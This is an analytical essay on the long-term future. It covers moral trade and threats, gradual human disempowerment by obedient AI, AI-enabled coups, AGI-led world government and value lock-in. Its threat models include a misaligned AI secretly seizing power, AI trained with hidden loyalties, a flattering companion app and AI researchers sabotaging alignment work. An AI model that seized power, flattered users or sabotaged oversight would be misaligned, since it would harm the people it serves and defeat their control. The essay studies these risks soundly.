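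A view can avoid this problem by placing the bound on humanity's own contribution. It then matters whether good and bad things are counted separately or together. Suppose that one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper bound, and one full of terrible lives gets halfway to an equally distant lower bound. Suppose also that humanity settles all 10²² stars within reach, and a single system ends up full of terrible lives.

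If the bound applies to goods and bads separately, the good systems contribute almost 1 and the bad one subtracts 0.5, leaving about 0.5. With ten bad systems, the total falls to about 0.09. This view is fussy because almost any suffering, however small a share of the whole, prevents a mostly-great future. If the bads are instead subtracted from the goods before the bound applies, the view is easygoing, because one bad system among 10²² makes no noticeable difference and the future is worth almost 1.

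Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the easygoing view implausible. They imagine a future in which galaxies of good lives exactly offset a million galaxies of terrible ones. The total value is zero, so this future is no better than extinction. On the easygoing view, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would make the future mostly-great. They also object that the view can favour extinction if bad outcomes have no lower bound, since a small chance of a terrible future could then outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

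This is the weakest part of their argument. They count strange results against the easygoing view, but the fussy views have strange results too. If goods and bads are counted separately, one bad star system can cancel half the value of a universe full of flourishing people. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If every view has results that are hard to believe, it is unclear why such results should count against the easygoing one in particular.

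The comparison also leaves out people whose values cannot be put on a single numerical scale. Many people might say that a world of artists and a world of scientists are both good, but deny that one is better, that they are equally good, or that one is worth a definite fraction of the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think such views are unreasonable, but their conclusion about "most plausible" views does not cover these.

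### A certain good world or a gamble on the best one

If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as a best feasible future (eutopia), then a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems odd. They point out that a gamble can be better and still be wrong to take, for instance because it imposes such a risk on everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that it would be reckless to follow their theory, but many people would also deny that the gamble is better.

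These people may be judging badly. Large numbers are hard to imagine, so common-sense utopia and a future a billion times larger can feel much the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare our judgements about utopia to the way people expect one more achievement to make them content, then want something else once they have it. Inhabitants of common-sense utopia might likewise see room for improvement that we cannot.

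The gamble also has a distracting feature, which is that extinction would kill everyone alive. In a cleaner test, the present generation would live out full lives and have no children. Some people would still prefer the certain utopia after allowing for all this, and the scale gives them no reason to change their minds, because its numbers come from judgements about gambles. Anyone who rejects 60–40 odds on reflection values common-sense utopia at more than about 0.54.

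People can also be unsure which theory of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with one linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on each of which it is worth 0.8. Someone who thinks the three views equally likely and averages the scores gets 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly-great.

But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the linear view more weight, because more is at stake on that view. They acknowledge that the choice of method can reverse the advice. In one of their examples, a risky plan is far worse than extinction by one method and clearly better than the safe plan by another.

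In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far, although its low score may make it sound barren.

### Will people aim for the best futures?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, also written with Moorhouse, asks whether future people will likewise aim at the best outcomes.

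A rich and free world might avoid a moral mistake if nearly everyone with power came to hold the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. In that case even a world dictator could create a mostly-great future, and a surprising number of early readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay believed one would. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt it. People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both.

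People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, like Scott Alexander's train lines, which share a route before they split. In the essay's simple model, each person's views follow a random walk, so a hundred times as much reflection puts people ten times as far apart on average. The model illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that reflection doesn't pull people towards the truth, which is the point in dispute.

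Very capable AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people would still have to want their advice. If you learned that after a million years of thought you would no longer see any reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Wealth doesn't guarantee generosity either. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

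Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If none exist, different people have little reason to reach the same view. Even two classical utilitarians who both want to fill the universe with happiness would have to agree on which experience is best and what kind of mind should have it. If the best experiences are far better than the rest, each of them would lose most of the value they could have had through even a small disagreement.

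The best futures are unlikely to come about by accident either. Self-interest can do a lot of good, as when traders make one another rich without meaning to. But people have little selfish reason to create happy strangers in distant galaxies, and they might gain from creating digital servants with bad lives.

### What trade could rescue

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a world where only some people care about the best outcomes, because those people could trade with the others. A rich collector with only a tiny share of the world's wealth might own most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, because most owners would rather have his money. "Moral trade" works the same way, except that at least one side is trying to make the world better rather than to benefit itself.

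Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority holds the total view. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the minority could fill the other 20 billion galaxies with flourishing lives. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. Both would much prefer this to splitting the resources.

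Trade helps much less when both sides hold linear views, because each wants every galaxy. Two religious groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though their values look alike. Each would find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist who mainly wants to preserve beautiful places.

If the correct view is linear, the value of the future therefore depends heavily on how much of the universe its supporters control at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences. People without linear preferences could sell their distant galaxies cheaply, so those with linear preferences would end up owning nearly all of them. If the altruists got 1% and the other owners produced nothing of value,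 the future would be worth about 0.01, or even less if the altruists disagreed with one another.

Trade also depends on many people having power, since a small ruling group might include nobody with the correct view. A majority could block good trades by banning things that only a minority values. Timing matters too, because people today might give up distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life, but they may want to keep the galaxies once they are already comfortable.

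### Threats and futures worse than nothing

The same power to bargain lets people make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice could demand resources from Bob and threaten to mistreat a great many animals if he refused. If he gave in, she would use the resources for things he considers worthless, and if he did not, the animals would suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice.

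Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose 1% of all resources go into producing the worst possible outcomes and the rest go into the best. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.98, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 1. If bad counts a hundred times as much, the future is slightly worse than extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves between four and ten times the weight of happiness. With a weight of ten, the future is worth 0.89, and it would be worse than extinction only if more than 9% of resources went into carrying out threats.

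The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough judgements about how likely a mostly-great future is on each kind of view.

| Kind of view | Nobody aims at the best outcome | Trade without threats | Trade with some threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, or bounded for the whole universe | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless other views fit well with it | Unlikely |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, goods and bads separate | Very unlikely | Likely | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction |
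| Bounded for humanity's contribution, goods and bads together | Fairly likely | Likely | Likely, unless bads count much more than goods |

Preventing threats would therefore help on most of these views. But a law against threats may be hard to write, because refusing to help someone can resemble a threat. If Alice says she will stop feeding stray animals unless Bob contributes, she might be blackmailing him or just short of money. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely. Public research on it is scarce, partly because writing about threats could prompt people to make them.

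MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. Some arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The five-factor model's average of 6.5% falls in this range only because the model has five factors. With three factors the average would be 15%, and with ten it would be about 2%.

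A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* thought the average value of the future might be zero, because future people could differ so much from us that their world is as likely to be bad as good. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left negative futures aside to keep their argument focused, and did not consider them very unlikely. If just one of the model's five factors can range from −1 to 1, the average is exactly zero. If it can range from −0.5 to 1, the average is half the model's original figure.

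Letting several factors go negative would make the model absurd. Two negative scores multiply to give a positive one, so a future with cruelty to both digital minds and animals could count as good. A better model would add up the harms separately, as some of the bounded views do. It would also treat the size of civilisation differently from the other factors, because filling more galaxies makes a good future better and a bad one worse.

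Another participant questioned whether people should aim at the best futures if they will probably miss. He compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. The advantage is that nobody needs to know what the best future is. But a society that kept making small improvements could become comfortable and never look for anything better, especially if everyone alive was happy and the only losers were people who would never exist.

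## Obedient AI and the loss of human influence

The people of a common-sense utopia might never notice its moral mistakes. If they did, they could change course, because the economy, the state and the army would still depend on them. AI could end that dependence while doing exactly what people told it to do. Firms and governments might gradually replace people with AI that does the same work better, until people had little influence left. Or a few people might use obedient AI to seize power from everyone else.

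### Institutions that need people

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors named the gradual version "gradual disempowerment". In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that people could lose control of civilisation even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever tried to take power. They reason that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems could not run without people.

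Employers need workers and also customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 100 and raises a pupil's lifetime taxes by 150. The ruler profits from paying for it, even without caring about the pupil. If machines do the work instead, schooling no longer raises those extra taxes, and only a ruler who cares about pupils will pay for it.

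Kulveit and his co-authors compare this future with countries that live on income from oil or other resources. Such a government can fund itself without taxing its citizens much, so it has less need to listen to them. Oil money hasn't had this effect in Norway, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens further than oil does. Oil states still need many people to staff ministries and break up protests, whereas AI could do those jobs too.

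Culture has also depended on people. Songs, stories and ideologies needed people to learn them and pass them on, and a group whose beliefs made its members starve or stop working tended not to last. If machines grow the food and write the stories, a belief that harms people could spread without weakening the economy that supports it.

The three losses could reinforce one another even if every AI system followed its instructions. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could lobby for looser rules, and a government that relied on those companies for revenue would have reason to agree. AI-generated news and entertainment could make the change seem natural or even admirable to voters, who would then not resist the next step.

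This is another possible case of extremal Goodhart. Profit has been a reasonable guide to whether a firm serves people, because people did the work and bought the products, but it may be a poor one in an economy where machines mostly trade with other machines.

People can depend on machines without losing control to them. They routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their practical influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. Disempowered people might still be numerous and rich, and hold all their old official positions.

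### Where the income would go

Whether AI makes workers economically unimportant depends on how easily it can replace them. A standard economic model with two inputs, human labour *L* and AI labour *A*, gives:

AI's share of income ÷ labour's share = *k* × (*A* ÷ *L*)^(1 − 1/*σ*)

Here *k* is a constant, and *σ* is the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how readily one input can replace the other. Suppose human and AI labour each start with half of all income, and the supply of AI labour then grows a hundredfold. If *σ* is 2, human labour's share falls to 9%. If *σ* is 1, it stays at 50%. If *σ* is 0.5, it rises to 99%, because production still needs human work, which is now scarce relative to AI labour.

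*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, says that where these gains go is a hard question that depends on several elasticities in several markets. Kulveit and his co-authors expect machines to outcompete people in almost every role, including companionship, which is close to the worst case for workers. People will keep more bargaining power if even a few essential tasks stay hard to automate.

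Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the argument fails even if human wages vanish. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have superhuman AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages and give people the money. He agrees that economic power could become very concentrated, but sees no reason why all humans should lose it.

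A made-up example shows how far this reply holds. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages and 40 to owners of capital. The poorer half of the population earns 20% of the wages and owns 2% of the capital, so it receives about 13% of all income. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, while wages fall to 5% of total income. The poorer half now has more than twice its old income, but its share has dropped to about 3%. A transfer worth 10% of total income would restore its old share.

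So the remedy is affordable, but the poorer half can no longer secure it by withholding work. Kulveit makes this point in the comments on Davidson's notes. Property and taxation rely on a state that enforces them, so people would depend more on the state's goodwill. When Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, another commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

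Kulveit also doubts that official ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King long ago lost the power to decide how to spend it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as a model of gradual change, but it doesn't refute Kulveit's narrower point that a title can survive for centuries after the power has gone.

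### Who shapes what people want

Davidson expects rich consumers to keep culture friendly to people. Machines may produce the films and the news, but people will choose which to watch. Those who choose badly will visibly do worse, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit replies that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in the United States, although the people behind them have very little money. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. But owners often want attention or profit, and many people already publish clickbait for a living.

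*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate conversations that showed such signs more favourably than others. This counts against Davidson's hope that consumers will choose what is good for them. However, the study measured potential harm from transcripts and did not follow users' lives afterwards. It also treats deference as harmless in itself, because someone can sensibly let an AI decide a question while keeping her own goals.

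One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes was more hopeful about persuasion. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers who flattered aristocrats were as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. If a side with 1% of the money spent on content could produce work nearly as engaging as a side with the other 99%, people could choose between them on the merits of what they said. This depends on both sides reaching the same audience, and the owners of the main platforms could prevent that.

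### Owners, voters and rivals

The loss of influence would be gradual, so people might respond to it as it appeared. *How to Count AIs* notes that they would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better once it begins, and to have powerful AI to help solve it. But votes help only if governments act in time, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy as one way people could lose control.

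Even if ordinary voters fail, the people at the top have strong reasons to protect themselves. Davidson thinks a few dozen people will control the leading countries and AI companies. If alignment is solved, honest AI advisers can tell them where their rivalry is heading, and he cannot see why they would keep competing until they lost everything. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few humans.

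Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control a large state or company. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. Another co-author adds that some leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they would stay rich and powerful for a century and then an AI would do as it pleased with what they had controlled. Each such bargain would put pressure on rivals who wanted to be more careful.

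The strength of this pressure depends on whether caution slows a group down permanently or only once. Suppose two blocs each start with half of the world's resources, and only one keeps people in charge. If doing so permanently lowers that bloc's annual growth rate by 20 percentage points, its share falls to 1% in about 23 years. If the bloc instead uses half its resources once to make its AI trustworthy, its share falls from 50% to 33% and stays there.

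Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument tend to expect alignment to be a one-time competitive disadvantage. They argue that a well-aligned AI can then compete as hard as any other and let people decide at the end how to use what it has gained, much as Shulman's patient colonists planned to do. Defenders expect the disadvantage to recur, because every new system needs checking and a rival can always move faster by skipping the checks. Neither side can yet measure how much effort it would take to check systems far more capable than today's.

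Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms selling AI products. Using slightly misaligned AI brings a competitive advantage, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it. Some decide that AI is humanity's worthy successor, and others stop caring what happens in twenty years. Companies stop selling AI that is honest on certain subjects because its answers embarrass them. Eventually an AI gives its owner a tiny benefit and directs more than 99% of the resources to purposes no human values. Nobody has to die in this scenario, which weakens the leaders' motive to stop it.

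He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but all humans lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The figure comes from what he calls very rough notes, written after a couple of days on the subject. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a danger doesn't have to be as serious as the worst ones to deserve attention.

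*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits the scenarios with greater realism for considering law, politics, culture and the economy together, but criticises them for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A public backlash, a war or a ban could interrupt it. That might not restore human influence, since a society that had already dismissed its human experts might struggle to manage without AI.

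### Soldiers who never refuse

Davidson takes the deliberate seizure of power more seriously. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he and his co-authors, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argue that AI could remove an old protection against tyranny, which is that a would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign, delay or tell a journalist.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If copies of one AI system replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance rises to about 90%. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not fully independent, but a plotter still cannot be sure in advance that they will all obey.

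Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could openly make the AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then deploy, including in the armed forces. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is exceptional at strategy, weapons design or hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might take over an automated army through a cyberattack, and that leaders already in office might use such an army to make their rule permanent. An automated police force could then put down any uprising, and the regime would have fewer human insiders who could bring it down, as insiders have done to many dictatorships.

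Refusal has also mattered between states. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether automated weapons can leave room for this kind of disobedience. It predicts that commanders will prefer AI because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control.

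The similarity between copies can also protect people. If developers succeed in training a military AI to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI that will not help with a coup. They also want AI systems inspected for hidden loyalties, and they want several independent bodies, rather than one leader, to have access to the strongest systems. Under these proposals, the rules for training military AI would matter as much as the rules for commanding an army.

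A dictator would also have to trust the machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that an AI agent only simulates loyalty, because it has no love of country or fear of prison, so it might break the regime's laws or undermine the regime. A commenter on the coup report argues that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked, that would suggest alignment was working. But anyone attempting such a coup would have to give AI enormous power with few humans to check it, which would also make a takeover by a misaligned system much easier.

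Governments can misuse far weaker systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that support authoritarian practices under different kinds of regime and finds recurring features, including excessive reliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight. These features also appear in democracies and do not require very accurate or advanced AI. This evidence concerns repression rather than coups, but it weakens the assumption that elected governments would use more capable systems safely.

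Hadshar thinks the gradual and deliberate routes could combine. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with her, a power grab would be easier once people had lost their economic importance, because they would have less power to resist and confusion about what was true would keep them from noticing. Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone would lose from this, including some current elites and the staff of AI companies that had fallen behind. They would have strong reason to unite against it, but they would need to recognise the danger while they still had bargaining power.

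### When an AI project becomes a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Hadshar consider how a group might also gain control of the world without planning a coup. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. If the first project to build AGI can use it to make much better AI very quickly, the project's lead might grow until it could disarm rival armies and stop anyone else from catching up. The project's governing board would then in effect be a world government, because the AI would follow the board's instructions.

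Caplan doubted that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody can rule out that one could. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. A government could seize a private company before it became too powerful, and other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the leading country shared its AI.

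They would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to run any project that might become a world government. Company boards weren't designed to govern countries, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. If one government in the coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist. They would exclude authoritarian states but offer them large benefits and credibly promise to respect their independence, because a frightened country might steal the AI or launch an attack.

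They say that widening the coalition to the whole world would add much less moral diversity than moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters. A rough calculation supports them. If one person in a thousand holds some important moral view, a dictator chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of holding it, while a random group of ten thousand will almost certainly include someone who does. But voters in allied democracies are not a random sample of humanity, and people outside the coalition need their interests protected as well as their ideas represented.

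Votes also need unusual rules. Suppose two countries start with equal populations, and one doubles its population every month by creating digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, it would have 99% of the votes after seven months. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving each country a fixed share, weighted so that small countries do not get vastly more votes per person. They admit that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. They also propose making the whole arrangement temporary, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat did with theirs, so that people could later use AI to help design a better one.

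These are weakly held suggestions in an unfinished note, and MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that such a project would be best overall. If the arrangement were temporary, no outside power could force the project to honour its expiry date. A promise to end the arrangement on time would be credible only if the members had a lasting way to check one another, or if the AI would refuse an order to break it.

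### What counts as misalignment

Davidson says the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. Kulveit's dispute with him is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit agrees if it means that an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but disagrees if it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well.

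The table applies three possible standards to four cases.

| Case | Does what its developer or operator intends | Serves its user's interests | Does what humanity would endorse on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI secretly seizes power for itself | No | No | No |
| A companion app flatters lonely users because flattery sells | Yes | No | No |
| An army's AI carries out its commander's coup | Yes | Yes, if the commander is the user | No |
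| Many firms' AI systems raise profits and together leave most people powerless | Yes | Yes, for each firm | No |

By the strictest standard, all four cases are alignment failures, but so is a loyal soldier's obedience to a cruel order. Under such a broad definition, it is almost true by definition that solving alignment would prevent these disasters. Solving it would also be much harder, because engineers would have to settle whose wishes count and how to reconcile them. By the loosest standard, alignment is a more manageable technical problem, but solving it would not prevent three of the four cases.

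Government AI shows why the middle ground is unstable too. Kulveit asks whether such a system should serve the state or the people who currently run it. If it serves the state, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends, but if it serves a president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not correct an AI that was pushing them aside, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. The answers depend largely on whether that purpose is in the AI's instructions or only in the constitution.

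Agreeing on terms does not fully resolve the disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit. Even by Kulveit's looser standard, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He suspects that slight misalignment would soon be fixed, because millions of AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could work on the problem for years, and each improvement would help with the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

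This reasoning assumes that people will want the improved systems. In Davidson's own counter-scenario, companies know how to build honest AI but choose not to sell it, because customers prefer flattery and governments prefer support for their policies. Better research would not fix that, and the customers might be the least likely to ask for a change.

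## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares a takeover by misaligned AI with six other cases: the spread of farming, cultural drift, slavery, permanent dictatorship, the moral mistakes of a comfortable society and the loss of human influence to obedient AI. The six differ in what changes, how fast it happens and whether anyone could undo it. The table's entries are rough judgements, because most of these losses have never happened on the largest scale.

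| Case | What changes | What amplifies it | How fast | What could correct it | Can it become permanent? | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition nobody chose, as with farming | Power, then values | Growth and conquest by the best competitors | Centuries or more, but far faster among digital minds | World government, agreements or strong defences | Yes, if the winners' advantage lasts | No |
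| Cultural drift | Values | One world culture with little selection | Decades to centuries | Rival cultures or deliberate reform | Unlikely on its own | No |
| An old moral error, such as slavery | Neither | Law, profit and conquest | Lasts for centuries | Revolt, dissent, persuasion and war | Only if something blocks reform | No |
| World dictatorship | Power | Control of all armed force | Years to centuries to arise | Splits among officials, bad successions, secession | Yes, but hard with human officials | No, but AI would help greatly |
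| A moral mistake in a rich, free world | Neither | Wealth and space settlement | Decades or more | Reflection and trade | Yes, once people have divided up space | No |
| Loss of influence to obedient AI | Power | Automated work and force | Decades, or days for a coup | Votes, rival powers, AI that refuses orders | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Power, and the values behind it | Superhuman ability | Perhaps days to years | Testing and human control before the takeover | Yes | Yes |

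Of the six cases, only cultural drift is mainly about changing values, though competition can also change them as a by-product. Slaveholding societies went wrong by keeping the values they had, and a dictator can ruin the future even if no one else's values change. Keeping human values fixed would therefore address one case and make others worse.

Each case becomes a lasting disaster only if people fail to correct it, but they fail for different reasons. Under competition, rivals defeat anyone who turns back. After values drift, people no longer miss what they have lost. A dictator silences critics, and a comfortable society may have no victims who can complain.

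Misaligned AI, like the other cases, calls for a comparison between civilisations. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the distant future is judging one civilisation to be worse than another, as we also do when we compare a dictatorship with a democracy, or a common-sense utopia with something better.

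### Drift against lock-in

Hanson's remedy for cultural drift is more variety and stronger selection, but Bostrom fears that strong selection could eliminate play and consciousness. Bostrom's remedy is a single authority that can restrain competition, but this would remove the foreign rivals that have helped bring down dictatorships.

Hanson makes a similar complaint in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias). In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries when people would be safe from disaster and could work out what matters before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could freeze values itself, and sooner than competition would. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people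 must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

A drifting society can still lock something in later, but permanent lock-in cannot be undone, which is a reason to tolerate some drift while people are unsure what to preserve. But a society may not be able to avoid lock-in forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, observe that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1% per century, the chance is 63% within ten thousand years. The values that last may then be whichever ones drift has produced by that time.

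Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through processes that people endorse in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is probably the best compromise available, but it is dangerous because many of the mechanisms that protect a fair vote could also protect a particular ideology.

### Futures nobody wants and futures almost everyone wants

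In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a world where civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. He classifies dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them.

The spread of farming comes closest to an outcome nobody wants, if foragers would have preferred to keep foraging. So does a future where competition leaves every human powerless. People in such cases share an interest in stopping but struggle to make an agreement that everyone keeps. A dictatorship suits a few people, so preventing one means denying any small group that much power. In a comfortable society that makes a moral mistake, most people have what they want, and better cooperation may only help them carry out the mistake more efficiently.

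Suppose each of ten independent regions has a 30% chance of mistreating digital minds. On average three regions will do so, but the chance that all ten will is about 1 in 170,000. If one government decides for everyone, the chance of mistreatment in all ten is 30%. The average amount of mistreatment is the same in both cases, but the divided world almost always has at least one region that treats digital minds better, and the others can learn from it.

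A future that few people want can also become one that most people want. Caplan feared that drugs or genetic engineering could do this, and in the Forethought essay MacAskill adds that a dictator with advanced AI could create new subjects who approved of him. Stalin, for example, might have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. Nobody in such a regime would complain, so the inhabitants' satisfaction would be little evidence that the regime was good.

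### Slow losses against permanent ones

Suppose civilisation will last a million years. A decline that halves the value of the next ten thousand years is as bad as losing five thousand good years. A permanent flaw that removes only 5% of the value of every year is as bad as losing fifty thousand, so it is ten times worse. This comparison gives future years the same weight as present ones, and the people who live through the decline might reasonably see it differently.

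The speed of a loss is not a reliable guide to whether it can be reversed. Farming took thousands of years to spread, yet people could not easily go back, while an army can seize a country quickly and lose it a year later.

### How a goal could last for millions of years

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He later called this a weak point of his argument, and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes). *AGI and Lock-in* makes the case much more fully. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and examines what such AI would make feasible rather than what people are likely to do.

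A lasting institution first needs a way to remember what its founders wanted. Writing preserves their words but not their judgement, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never considered. A digital mind could answer new questions. It might be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

The institution must then protect this mind from damage. Digital error correction can do this by keeping several copies of each piece of data and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about one time in 3,400, and the majority of nine about one time in 80 million. Regularly comparing and repairing the copies stops errors from building up. Keeping copies in many distant places protects against earthquakes and fires, which can destroy everything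 in one building.

A working AI has to learn about the world, and its goals might shift as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could run several untouched copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

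Finally, AI could enforce the goals by replacing the soldiers and officials who might rebel and by watching everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues reported in 2022 that renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI guard for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the guards would cost about 6% of world output. The researchers expect cheaper computing and a richer world to make this affordable. They also doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely, since it might only have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or escaping into space.

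### What this would require

The argument depends on someone solving at least a simple version of the alignment problem. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods, and human-level AI might be enough. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so failure would not bring back ordinary politics.

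The institution also needs overwhelming power or very strong defences. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Its most confident claim is about millions of years on Earth, where a regime that did not mind stagnation could halt technology and philosophy to avoid anything that might change its goals. Lasting for trillions of years would mean leaving Earth and perhaps meeting equally powerful aliens. Hanson expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word.

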